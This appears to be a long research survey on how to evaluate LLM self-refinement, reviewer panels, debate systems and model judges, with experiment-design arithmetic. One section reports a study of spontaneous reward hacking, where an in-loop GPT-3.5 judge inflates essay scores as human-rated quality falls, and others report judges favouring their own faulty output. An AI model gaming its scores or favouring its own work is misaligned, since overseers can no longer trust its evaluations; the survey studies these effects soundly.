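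Different models still add something, since nine judges with identical errors would be worth only one vote. The models also had to match the majority of 100 human annotators on items that people often disagree about, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. These judges only voted, whereas a reviewer in a refinement panel can change the result by pointing out a fault that no one else saw. The more recent *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared errors. LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a judge of a different type, and the correlation persisted with each company's more capable models.

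### Preference for one's own text

The other reason to change the reviewer is that models tend to favour text they wrote themselves. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this on LiveCodeBench, where running the programs gives the right verdict. Twelve models judged whether each program would pass each test. For tests that a program failed, the measure is

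self-preference ratio = share wrongly marked as passed for the judge's own programs / same share for unrelated models' programs

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5, although four of the 12 judges showed no clear preference. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, so its ratio compares two small numbers. The 5,685 tests come from only 177 problems, so a few of GPT-5's own faulty programs, each failing many tests, could account for much of its ratio. The published interval of 17 to 25 treats the tests as independent.

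A high ratio also doesn't prove that the model favours its own text. If a model misreads a problem while writing a program, it may misread it again while judging, and accept the program for that reason. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They asked judges to choose between two answers, one of which was the judge's own wrong or inferior answer. They then replaced that answer with an equally wrong one from another model and asked again:

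excess = probability of choosing the judge's own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer

On one set of programming tasks, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own failing programs 29.6% of its vote, only 1.0 point more than it gave other models' failing programs. Across 37,448 comparisons with 16 models, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, in which another model's wrong answer replaced the judge's own. The rest reflects the judge's difficulty with questions it had already failed. The results were consistent when the replacement contained the same wrong answer as the judge's own, so the choice of replacement probably doesn't explain the drop.

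Some self-preference remained, especially in larger models. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own failing programs 25.8% of its vote, 10.3 points more than it gave other models'. But GPT-4 chose its own inferior news summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior ones. Changing the reviewer to avoid self-preference would therefore help only with some models. A different model of similar ability would still have trouble with the same hard questions. Current models probably have this limitation too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

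*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that stronger models prefer their own answers more, but that much of this preference is justified because those answers are better. It also reports that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful part of the preference, whereas Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning had inconsistent effects once they applied their control. In the code study, a reviewer with less preference for the draft could have repaired more errors but also broken more correct programs. GPT-5.5 broke more of Claude's correct programs but did not repair more errors.

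## Feedback on research papers: one critique compared with debate systems

Hidden tests can show whether a program was fixed after a review, but no such test exists for comments on a research paper. Somebody has to judge either the comments or the revised paper, and which method is rated best sometimes depends on the choice of judge.

### Three reports on 44 papers

Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, compared AI reports on 44 meta-analyses in economics, studies that statistically combine the results of many earlier ones. The researchers who wrote them each ranked three reports on their own paper by how useful they were for improving it. One report came from a single review by a leading model. The other two came from mad-research and paper-workshop, debate tools that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. The researchers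 didn't know which method had produced which report, and all the reports shared a template and length.

The authors preferred the single review, ranking it on average 0.66 places above mad-research (95% interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). Three ranks without ties add up to six, so these leads imply average positions of about 1.59 for the single review, 2.16 for paper-workshop and 2.25 for mad-research. In random rankings of three reports, any two are 4/3 places apart on average. If the average gap was the same here, about 75% of the authors preferred the single review to mad-research and 71% preferred it to paper-workshop.

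Paper-workshop lost to the single review despite using about 30 times as many tokens, so a smaller budget can't be the reason. This comparison can't identify the actual reason, because a debate tool and a single review differ in several ways at once.

The common template removes differences in critique length, which mattered a great deal in translation, where short critiques led to better revisions than long ones. It may also hide a strength of debate, because if several agents find 20 sound objections and the template has room for six, the authors never see the other 14.

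*MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024) divided a paper's text among several agents, partly because the whole text could exceed the underlying model's input limit. A single current model can usually read the whole paper, so this advantage of using several agents has largely disappeared.

### What pre-registration and author ranking add

Pre-registration, in which researchers record their plan in a public archive before they have the results, makes it harder to choose a favourable comparison afterwards, such as the best of three perspectives or the best of several debate configurations. Havranek and Irsova's expectations also make the result more credible, because they had good reason to make their debate tools work well. Neither point shows that the result holds for other fields or tools, and they answer the question in their title with "Probably not, at least for meta-analyses in economics."

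Authors are well placed to judge comments on their own work because they know which objections rest on a misreading, which analyses they have already tried and which changes their data allow. The comparison is also paired, since each author ranked all three reports on the same paper.

But a report that an author finds useful isn't necessarily correct. An author may prefer a list of easy improvements to an objection that undermines the main result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a more detailed way to assess reviews of papers in Nature-family journals, by rating each comment separately for correctness, significance and sufficient evidence. Researchers could use such ratings to distinguish a report with one decisive objection from one with six agreeable suggestions.

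The experiment also did not test revision, the last step of refinement, because the papers were already finished. It measured how useful the feedback seemed, not whether a revision based on the single review would be better than one based on a debate.

### Six reviewers who discuss their comments

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discuss More, Comment Less*, did compare revised papers, and they report gains from discussion. Two AI writing systems, ARIS and PaperOrchestra, each wrote 40 papers from research ideas and experiment logs, then revised them after a review. The reviewing system, RoundtableReview, uses six copies of the model GLM-5.2 with different roles and different sources to search. The academic expert reads survey papers, for example, while the industry manager searches patents. A review has four steps:

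- independent review: each reviewer writes up to three comments
- scrutiny: each reviewer assesses the others' comments, and a comment drops out if at least three of the other five reject it
- revision and vote: reviewers keep, revise or withdraw their own comments, then vote on what remains
- synthesis: a chair, which is another agent, merges the approved comments into three to six recommendations

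The arm without discussion kept the independent reviews by the same six roles. This is a better control than a single reviewer because it keeps the different perspectives. But it has fewer passes, since discussion also gives each reviewer a second look at its own comments. An arm in which reviewers recheck their comments alone would control for the extra pass, as solitary revision does for debate.

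Removing discussion generally made the revisions less successful against the first drafts, mainly with PaperOrchestra. When judges compared the revised papers directly, the effect of discussion varied with the writing system. These results modestly support a system built around discussion. Weighting some reviewers' votes more heavily helped more consistently, but Zhou and colleagues had tuned the weights. If they tuned them on the test papers, the comparison could favour the full system.

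The panel comments less than a single reviewer, and the chair's limit of six recommendations is a more likely cause than discussion. The full system gave 4.2 or 4.3 recommendations per paper, depending on the writing system, while a single GLM-5.2 reviewer gave 15.2 or 17.6. Zhou and colleagues credit discussion and collective selection for the difference, but the version without discussion also gave only 4.4 or 4.5 recommendations, even though its six independent reviewers could write up to 18 comments.

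The single GLM-5.2 reviewer is the closest equivalent to the single review in the economics experiment. The table shows the percentage of papers for which each judge preferred the version revised after each kind of review.

| Writing system | Judge | Single reviewer | Tie | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIS | Claude Fable 5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 42.5 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.0 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| | Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
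| PaperOrchestra | Claude Fable 5 | 42.5 | 20.0 | 37.5 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| | Qwen3.8-Max | 17.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |

The single reviewer is ahead in three rows and the panel in two. Zhou and colleagues still consider the panel more effective at improving ARIS papers, because papers revised after a panel review beat their first drafts more often. With GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, they did so 97.5% of the time, compared with 75.0% after a single review. But when the same judge compared the two revised papers directly, it usually chose the one revised after the single review.

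These results are compatible, because a win rate against the first draft measures how often a revision helps but not by how much. Four safe changes may nearly always produce a slightly better paper, while 17 changes may spoil a few papers and improve the rest much more. Both revisions start from the same first draft, so the direct comparison shows which review led to the better paper.

Human judges disagreed with the model judges and preferred the panel's versions with both writing systems. A PhD researcher and two graduate students compared revised versions of six papers without knowing which method had produced them. For ARIS, the percentages correspond to 14 of 18 judgments for the panel and two for the single reviewer. But the human judges agreed poorly with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.087, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be low when most verdicts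 favour the same side, so this figure may understate their agreement, but three people and six papers are too few to outweigh the model judges' results.

The human judges and GPT-5.6 Sol both rated the panel's ARIS papers as clearer, but they differed on scientific depth. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred the single reviewer's versions by 70.0% to 17.5%, while the most common human verdict was a tie. The single reviewer's longer list of comments may have led to deeper papers, or it may only have led to added material that the model wrongly counted as depth.

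Neither set of results shows how much any review contributed, because no arm revised the papers without one.

### A debate replaced by a single response

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stud
ied an earlier stage of research. Its system, InsightAgents, writes research proposals on topics in language technology. It collects related papers, summarises three lines of research and gives one summary to each of three expert agents, all copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. The experts choose a problem and develop a shared proposal over three rounds of debate. A moderator merges their contributions, and a critic points out weaknesses in each draft.

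On 100 topics, two model judges ranked InsightAgents above three other systems, but those comparisons didn't control for cost. The ablations are closer to a controlled test. For 30 topics, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the full system's proposal with proposals from versions that each lacked one component. The table gives each reduced version's win rate against the full system in percent, counting ties as half a win, so 50 means no difference.

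| Version | Novelty | Significance | Feasibility | Clarity | Expected effectiveness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles and abstracts in place of summaries | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 | 51.7 | 45.0 | 47.3 |
| Summaries written without searching the literature | 43.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 |
| No debate | 19.2 | 40.0 | 51.7 | 42.5 | 11.7 | 33.0 |

In the arm without debate, one agent received all three summaries. In a single response, it chose a problem, drafted a proposal, reviewed the draft against the critic's five criteria and revised it. A final rewrite gave the proposal the same format and length as the full system's.

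This arm closely matches the debate system in information but not in the amount of work. The three experts go through two rounds of problem selection and three of debate, for a total of 15 turns, not counting the moderator and critic. The single agent has one response and the rewrite. The loss could therefore come from fewer passes, fewer tokens, no separate critic or no exchange between perspectives. Ma and colleagues credit "multi-agent discussion and iterative refinement" together, and the ablation can't separate the two.

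Two more arms could help separate the effect of extra rounds from the effect of different perspectives. One would keep the full system's critic and number of rounds but replace the three experts with a single agent that has all three summaries. The other would keep the usual debate among three experts but give each of them all three summaries, so that they no longer differ in what they know.

With 30 topics, each score in the table has a standard error of up to about nine points. The losses on novelty and expected effectiveness are too large to be due to chance, but the losses on significance and clarity could be. Expected effectiveness is only the judge's forecast, because nobody carried out the proposed experiments.

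The version that didn't search the literature scored almost as well as the full system. Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge's familiarity with the older papers that this version's proposals cite. That is plausible, but if familiarity can raise a score, other features that have little to do with quality may also have affected the comparison with the version without debate.

Two human researchers judged proposals on ten topics as a check on the model judges. The researchers and the models preferred opposite proposals in only 7.3 to 10.0% of comparisons, though this measure doesn't count cases where one preferred a proposal and the other called a tie as contradictions. Their verdicts matched exactly in 63.7 to 65.0% of comparisons, while the two researchers matched each other in 44.0%. The researchers also ranked InsightAgents first, but they compared it only with the three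 other systems, so no person judged the proposals written without debate.

### When the judge takes part in the revision

A biased judge can still compare two methods fairly if the bias is the same for both:

measured difference = real difference + (bias towards method A − bias towards method B)

The second term is zero when the two biases are equal. If the bias grows with the number of passes, the term makes the method with more passes look better than it is.

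Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found such a bias. One instance of GPT-3.5 revised each of 23 college application essays five times, following comments and scores from another instance that acted as judge. Three human readers scored each version with the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. Nobody read two versions from the same series of revisions. An outside judge, also GPT-3.5, scored each version without seeing the conversation.

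The judge in the loop gave the original essays scores similar to the human ones. Its scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, even as the human scores fell for the last versions. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a process raises the score used to measure quality without improving quality. Grammar was the only part of the rubric on which both the judge's and the human scores kept rising.

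The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores depended more on whether the writer and the judge saw the same number of previous rounds of the exchange than on how many they saw. Each saw either one or three. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant.

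Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and the judge share the same weaknesses because they are the same model, so revision drifts towards text that both overrate. This can't be the whole explanation, because the outside judge was the same model too, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The difference was that the judge in the loop had the conversation in its input when it scored an essay. It may have given credit for changes it had just requested, whether or not they improved the essay. A fresh session made little difference to finding errors in Song's experiments, but it seems to matter a great deal for scoring successive versions.

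GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human scores for its later versions rose. Both models are several generations old, so the size of the effect may be quite different today. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) gives a more recent example, from a system that wrote five papers. The system's own reviewer gave them 5.0 out of 5 for how easily readers could verify the results. Two outside models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, gave averages of 4.3 and 2.8.

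The result points the same way as in the essay experiment, but the cause is less clear because the inside reviewer was a different model, could consult the research records and read the first drafts. The outside judges also differed more from each other than Gemini did from the inside reviewer. They averaged 5.4 and 4.1 on a ten-point scale of overall quality, although two reviews of the same paper by the same model differed by only about half a point. Repeating one model's review can therefore produce a stable score that another model would not give.

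### Which judges to trust

A judge that has advised the writer shouldn't decide whether the revisions worked. A model judge should at least run in a fresh session, have no information about which method produced which text, and compare each pair of texts in both orders. It should also come from a different model family than the writer, to avoid self-preference.

Even a judge from another model family can reverse the result. Havranek and Irsova had three AI judges assess the reports on the economics papers. Only Gemini came from a model family that had written none of them. Among the three AI reports, it would have ranked paper-workshop first, whereas the authors preferred the single review. All three reports had the same length and template, so neither can explain the difference.

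The judges disagreed even more about human work. All three AI judges almost always ranked the real journal referee's report last, while authors who remembered that report usually ranked it first and never last. The authors may have been biased towards the referee's advice because they had already used it, and the AI judges may have been biased against it because the finished paper had already addressed the comments. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), a blog post about a study by Serafin Grundl, describes a similar pattern. Every model that judged the work ranked human researchers below three AI systems, although people and AI obtained similar median estimates. The human estimates included more extreme values, so the lower ranking may have been partly deserved.

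No fixed correction can remove these disagreements between people and model judges, because their direction changes. In the economics experiment, people preferred the single review, while Gemini preferred a debate tool. With the ARIS papers, people preferred the panel's versions, while two of the three model judges preferred the single reviewer's.

The most trustworthy judges for comparing refinement methods on open-ended work are therefore people who know the subject but don't know which method produced the text. Authors can judge whether comments on their paper are useful, but independent experts should judge the revised paper. The comparison needs enough experts and papers to show whether the experts agree, and three readers and six papers are too few. A model judge can extend the comparison to more texts once its verdicts have matched human verdicts on a sample from the same two methods.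 Agreement on a different comparison isn't enough, because its verdicts may match people's on two complete systems and still be wrong about the effect of removing the debate from one of them.

Havranek and Irsova's experiment comes closest to this standard, though only for the usefulness of comments. In the other two studies, people compared the full system with other systems, and the evidence that discussion itself helped comes from model judges.

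## What the cases hold constant, and an experiment that separates the effects

The table below shows one comparison from each main study. "Yes" means the two arms were equal in that respect, and "No" means they differed or the study doesn't report the figure. "Tested" marks what the study was designed to vary.

| Contrast | Passes or answers | Critiques | Tokens | Context | Model | Selection | What the difference measures |
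|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues: reviewer with and without a perspective | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | One reviewer's instructions, plus picking the best of three |
| Song: fresh session and same session | Yes | Yes | No | Tested | Yes | Yes | Hiding the conversation and the request, plus a change of language |
| Tao and colleagues: revised answer and new answer | Yes | Yes | No | Tested | Yes | Yes | Seeing an earlier answer |
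| Verma: retry with and without the failed program | Limit only | Yes | No | Tested | Yes | Yes | Seeing one's own failed attempt |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna: debate and solitary revision | Yes | Tested | No | Tested | Yes | Yes | Reading nine peers' answers |
| Ferreira and colleagues: debate and nine votes | Yes | Tested | Output only | Tested | Yes | Yes | Exchange between agents |
| Wang and colleagues: reviewers with and without personas | Limit only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reviewers' strictness |
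| Xiang and colleagues: review by the other model and self-review | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Tested | Yes | The reviewer's model, including its strength |
| Liu and colleagues: another model's critique and one's own | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Tested | Yes | The critic's model, plus the length and wording of its critique |
| Wan and colleagues: mixed pair and two copies | Limit only | Yes | No | Yes | Tested | Yes | Mixing two models of similar strength |

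None of these contrasts matches total tokens. "Limit only" means both arms had the same maximum number of passes but could stop at different points. In Wang and colleagues' review system, for example, the author revises only after a rejection. Stricter reviewers probably cause more revisions, so the measured effect of the personas may come partly from extra passes.

The studies of feedback on research papers are missing from the table because they compare whole systems, which differ in most of its columns.

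Only two of the contrasts, Wang and colleagues' personas and Wan and colleagues' mixed pairs, compare varied reviewers with the same number of identical ones. Neither also varies the number of passes, so they can't show whether the effects of more passes and more varied reviewers are additive.

### Seven arms

An experiment that separates these effects needs seven arms. Six of them start from the same saved drafts, so that no method benefits from starting with a better draft. In a panel, all three reviewers read the draft and one revision uses all their critiques. In a sequence, each critique leads to a revision before the next reviewer reads the text. Plain reviewers have no assigned perspective, and mixed reviewers each have a different one. The scores are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

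| Arm | Critiques | Revisions | Model calls | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| One plain pass | 1 | 1 | 3 | 56 |
| Plain sequence | 3 | 3 | 7 | 58 |
| Plain panel | 3 | 1 | 5 | 60 |
| Mixed panel | 3 | 1 | 5 | 63 |
| Mixed sequence | 3 | 3 | 7 | Discussed below |
| Independent redraws | 0 | 0 | Set by the budget | Discussed below |

The mixed panel scores 63 and the plain panel, which has the same number of critiques, scores 60, so diversity adds 3 points (63 − 60). In a study with only a draft, one plain pass and a mixed panel, diversity would appear to add 7 points (63 − 56), because the 4 points from the mixed panel's two additional critiques would be counted as diversity. The first pass accounts for the other 6 points of the 13-point total gain.

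If the mixed reviewers check facts, argument and wording, the plain reviewers should receive all three criteria in one neutral prompt. The two panels then have the same instructions in total and differ only in how they divide the work. A plain prompt with only a general request for improvements would leave the plain panel without criteria that the mixed panel has. The prompts for interview coding had this problem.

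The experiment should also control for length, since three critiques are usually longer than one and short critiques led to better translations than long ones. Liu and colleagues recommend treating the critic's identity, the content of the critique and its presentation as separate choices, and suggest testing versions of equal length. Both panels should therefore have the same word limit. A further arm could use one plain reviewer, asked for as many comments as a panel makes. This would show how much of the 4 points comes from having more comments and how much from having more reviewers.

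Even the 3 points may not come from diversity, because one of the three perspectives may simply be a better prompt than the plain one. Three more panels can test this, one made up of three fact-checkers, one of three critics of argument and one of three critics of wording. Suppose they score 60, 61 and 65. Their average is 62, so the perspectives add 2 points to the plain panel's 60, and mixing them adds only the remaining 1. In this example, the best choice would be the panel that scored 65, whose three reviewers all have the same perspective.

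For a panel of three different models, the corresponding controls are three panels, each made of three copies of one model. Wan and colleagues used this kind of control when they compared a mixed pair with the average of two same-model pairs.

### Whether passes and diversity interact

The two sequences show whether diversity has the same effect over three passes as in one pooled revision. An interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on another:

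interaction = (mixed sequence − plain sequence) − (mixed panel − plain panel)

With the invented scores, the second bracket is 3. If the mixed sequence scores 61, the first bracket is also 3. Diversity then adds the same amount in either arrangement, so there is no interaction and an experimenter can add the two effects.

If the mixed sequence scores 65, diversity adds 7 points in sequence and the interaction is +4. This could happen if copies of one reviewer stop finding new faults sooner than different reviewers do. Adding up the separate effects would then underestimate the full system's score.

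If the mixed sequence scores 59, diversity adds only 1 point and the interaction is −2. Later reviewers may be undoing earlier improvements. For instance, a reviewer of wording might delete a qualification that makes a sentence clumsy, even though the fact-checker had asked for it.

The order of the reviewers can matter in a mixed sequence, because no later reviewer can change the last one's revisions. Three reviewers can work in six orders, and the experimenter should spread all six evenly over the items, since the result may otherwise reflect one good order. The panel also has to merge three critiques at once, which a sequence never does, so an interaction may come partly from the merging. Saving the text after every revision would show whether later reviewers remove earlier corrections.

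### Equal calls and equal tokens

The redraws test whether the same budget would help more if the model simply answered again several times. The number of redraws depends on how "the same budget" is defined. Suppose the task takes 500 tokens, each draft or revision 1,000 and each critique 300. The panel's five calls then use 2,900 output tokens and 7,400 input tokens. The input is larger because every reviewer reads the task and the draft, and the reviser reads both plus the critiques.

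| Budget | Panel | One redraw | Redraws that match the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Output tokens | 2,900 | 1,000 | About 3 |
| All tokens | 10,300 | 1,500 | About 7 |

These figures assume that a program picks the result by vote, which uses almost no tokens. For an essay or a report, a judge has to read the candidates. If one call reads the task and all the candidates, the same total number of tokens allows only about four redraws.

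Matching methods by calls differs most from matching them by tokens when one method reads much more than it writes, as debate does. Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with nine votes, but matching debate's total tokens would have taken about 31 votes. Nine votes matched debate's output tokens only on average, since debate generated 16% fewer than voting on school mathematics and 26% more on biographies.

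None of the three budgets is always right, because output tokens take longer to produce and usually cost more than input tokens, and a provider may charge less for input it has already processed. The simplest solution is to save seven redraws for each item and score the first three, the first five and all seven. If the panel beats all three versions, the choice of budget doesn't affect the conclusion. If it beats three redraws but loses to seven, the conclusion holds only for a user who pays mainly for output.

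A mismatch is also harmless when it favours the losing arm. For the smallest model in Verma's experiment, simply repeating the request solved the most tasks and used 63,000 output tokens in total. Retries with test results used 129,000, and retries that also included a written diagnosis used 345,000.

Redraws also need some randomness, because at temperature zero a model tends to return the same answer every time. Verma noticed this before running the experiment and raised the temperature for every kind of retry. Otherwise, any feedback that led to a different program would have had an unfair advantage over redrawing.

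If the redraws scored 64 in the invented example, diversity would still have a 3-point effect, but a user would do better to use redraws than a mixed panel.

### How many items and runs

Small contrasts need large samples. Let d be the true difference between two arms, and s the standard deviation of the difference from item to item. The number of items for a paired test is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

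The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d. With s = 15 and d = 3, the experiment needs about 196 items. The misleading 7-point contrast needs only 36. With 36 items, the experiment would usually detect the 7-point difference but would have only about a 22% chance of detecting the 3-point effect of diversity.

Detecting an interaction takes even more items, because an interaction is a difference between two differences. If the two differences vary independently, the interaction's standard deviation is about 21, and detecting an interaction of 4 points takes about 220 items, while detecting one of 3 points takes about 390.

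Right-or-wrong answers vary more than graded scores. If two arms' results differ on 20% of questions, s is about 45 percentage points, and detecting a 3-point difference takes roughly 1,700 questions. With 100 questions, a common number in these studies, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

Repeated runs of the same questions show how much the model varies on those questions, but not how the result would change with other questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran their 100-question tests three times and report 95% margins of about 5.6 points for single accuracies near 60%. That margin would be right for 300 different questions, but they give a maximum margin of 9.8 points for 100 questions.

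Repeated runs are still necessary because averaging over many items removes much of the variation between runs, but not a change that affects a whole run. Across the three runs of Song's artifact-only arm, F1 had a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. The arm's average lead of 6.9 points over repeated same-session review is only about 1.5 standard errors if the runs are treated as the sample instead of the artifacts.

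If both arms varied that much from run to run, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 97 runs of each. With a standard deviation of 2 points, seven runs of each would be enough. These numbers are rough because three runs are too few to estimate the variation well. Tao and colleagues ran each arm ten times, which gives a much better estimate.

Choosing the best arm after seeing the scores adds another error. If three arms are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above their true mean. If the standard deviation is 2 points, that is a gain of 1.7 points, more than half of the invented effect of diversity. To avoid this error, a researcher can choose the perspective on one set of items and report its score on another. The researcher can also name the main contrast in advance, which here is mixed panel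 minus plain panel.

A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how easily chance variation can be mistaken for an interaction. They mixed GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x22b in their review system and tested it on GPQA. The table gives accuracy in percent with Mixtral as the author.

| Reviewers | Mixtral as meta-reviewer | GPT-3.5 as meta-reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| One of each model | 43.5 | 42.2 |
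| Two copies of GPT-3.5 | 41.7 | 46.4 |

Replacing the mixed reviewers with two copies of GPT-3.5 lowers accuracy by 1.8 points with one meta-reviewer and raises it by 4.2 with the other, a difference of 6.0 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best score, 46.4%, shows an unexpected synergy between models. But if each score is based on 300 independent answers, as their general setup implies, the standard error is about 2.9 points for each score and about 5.7 for the 6.0-point difference.

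The best of the four scores is also 2.9 points above their average. If all four arms were equally good, chance alone would put the best about 3.0 points above the average, so this result is not evidence that any of these combinations is better than the others.

### How many reviewers a panel is worth

Kohli's formula for the number of effectively independent judges also applies to reviewers. It comes from the variance of an average. If k reviewers have errors of equal variance v and an average correlation of r, their average has a variance of v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k, while an average of n independent reviewers has a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives:

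n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.6 count as 3/2.2, or about 1.36 independent ones. Adding more reviewers with the same correlation can never raise that number above 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If different perspectives lower the correlation to 0.4, three reviewers count as about 1.67 independent ones, the same as an unlimited number of reviewers correlated at 0.6.

The correlation also shows whether the mixed panel is actually more diverse than the plain one. The experimenter can plant errors in some drafts, record which ones each reviewer misses, and calculate r for both panels. If r is 0.60 for the plain panel and 0.58 for the mixed one, the mixed reviewers count as 1.39 independent reviewers instead of 1.36. The experiment has then hardly tested diversity, even if the reviewers' instructions look very different. Similarly, the more diverse personas in Ferreira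 and colleagues' study didn't disagree more in the first round of debate.

The formula applies to averages and is only a rough guide to votes. It can't predict the score of a panel that pools its critiques, because one reviewer who notices a fault can change the revision even if the other two miss it. If three reviewers each find half of the errors, together they find 87.5% when their misses are independent and 50% when they all find the same ones. Pooling also adds every reviewer's false alarms, which the formula leaves out.

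### One model in every role

None of the seven arms depends on the number of agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) compares a workflow, which is a set of agents with rules about which one acts next and what it sees, with a single model that plays each role in turn. Its proof implies that the number of agents has no effect of its own when they are all copies of one model.

One model can make the same four calls as a panel of three reviewers and a reviser, using each reviewer's prompt in turn and then the reviser's. Its first call has the same input as the first reviewer's, so each possible reply has the same probability. Given the same earlier replies, each later call also has the same input, so its possible replies have the same probabilities too. The single model therefore produces every possible record of the work with the same probability as the separate agents.

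The proof has three conditions:

- tools, such as a calculator, return the same result whenever they get the same input
- the choice of the next agent depends only on the visible text and the tool results
- the model's replies involve no chance, or both versions use the same random numbers

The last condition is stricter than necessary. With ordinary random sampling, two runs usually differ, but each possible result still has the same probability in both.

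The result is almost true by definition, since an agent in such a workflow is just a model call with its own prompt and input. It is useful because it rules out the number of agents as a separate explanation. If three agents outperform one, the cause must be the number of calls, their prompts, their inputs, the tools or the way the workflow combines the replies. The proof doesn't show that one call can replace four, since the single model makes just as many calls. It also doesn't cover workflows that use different models.

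Unlike the proof, the practical version in the same paper keeps everything in one conversation and adds each new role's prompt at the end. A second reviewer then sees the first reviewer's critique, so the reviews are no longer independent. Copying a panel exactly would require hiding the earlier critiques, which amounts to starting a fresh session for each reviewer.

The paper tested this version with GPT-4o mini on six sets of coding, mathematics and reading tasks. The workflows came from two programs that design them automatically, AFlow and OneFlow. The table gives scores in percent, with the score for separate agents before the slash and the score for one conversation after it.

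| Task set | AFlow | OneFlow |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 / 91.1 | 91.6 / 92.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 / 78.8 | 81.1 / 81.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 / 92.9 | 93.0 / 93.3 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 55.6 / 53.8 | 53.4 / 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 72.1 / 68.4 | 73.5 / 73.5 |
| DROP (reading) | 83.1 / 81.1 | 81.1 / 81.7 |
| Average | 78.9 / 77.7 | 79.0 / 79.4 |

The paper concludes that one conversation matches or slightly exceeds separate agents. This is fair for OneFlow, but AFlow lost 3.7 points on HotpotQA, where repeated runs differed by only a few tenths of a point. The proof requires each call to see the same text, which isn't true of this version, so the loss doesn't contradict it. The loss suggests that what each agent can see matters, at least for some workflows.

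Keeping one conversation saves money because the model can reuse stored calculations for text it has already read, while separate agents process much of the same text again. For AFlow on HotpotQA, the cost fell from $1.44 to an estimated $0.53. The estimate assumes ideal storage because the researchers couldn't control storage on OpenAI's servers.

They measured speed directly with an open model, Qwen-3 8B. On HumanEval, AFlow took about as long in one conversation as with separate agents. OneFlow took 4.8 seconds per problem in one conversation, compared with 4.3 with separate agents, and the system completed 31% fewer problems per second. The savings therefore depend on the workflow and on how the provider charges for repeated text.

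### Six workflows against one agent

If the number of agents has no effect of its own, systems with several agents could do better or worse than a single agent, depending on their other features. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with six published workflows on ten sets of tasks. All used GPT-4.1 with the same tools and scoring. The table gives averages over three runs of 3,302 tasks.

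| System | How it works | Correct (%) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent controls the whole task | 76.7 | 23,713 |
| EvoAgent | Evolves the agents' prompts | 79.7 | 30,037 |
| ChatEval | Agents with expert roles debate | 74.9 | 103,023 |
| LLM-Debate | Agents debate candidate answers | 74.7 | 32,987 |
| Jarvis | Plans the task and delegates parts | 69.3 | 8,654 |
| CAMEL | Agents with assigned roles exchange messages | 68.6 | 7,725 |
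| AutoGen | Agents hold a conversation | 67.9 | 11,635 |

Only EvoAgent beat the single agent, and it did so in all three runs. ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and still did worse. The three weakest workflows used half the single agent's tokens or less, so their low scores may be partly due to a lack of computation. Fu and colleagues gave each execution of the basic agent the same step limit, but a workflow could start as many executions as it needed. They say that the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the number of agents or of any single component.

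Much of EvoAgent's lead over the single agent comes from BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles. EvoAgent solved about 101 more tasks per run, and 65 of those were in BBH. Without BBH, its lead falls from 3.0 points to 1.2. EvoAgent also used a third fewer tokens on BBH than the single agent, so extra computation can't explain the gain there. Its evolved prompts are a more likely cause, and running a single agent with the same prompts could test this.

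The lead also didn't carry over to GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web searches and other tools. EvoAgent solved 60 and the single agent 62, while Jarvis, one of the weaker workflows on the main tasks, solved 77. These figures come from a single run, but they show how much a ranking can depend on the choice of tasks.

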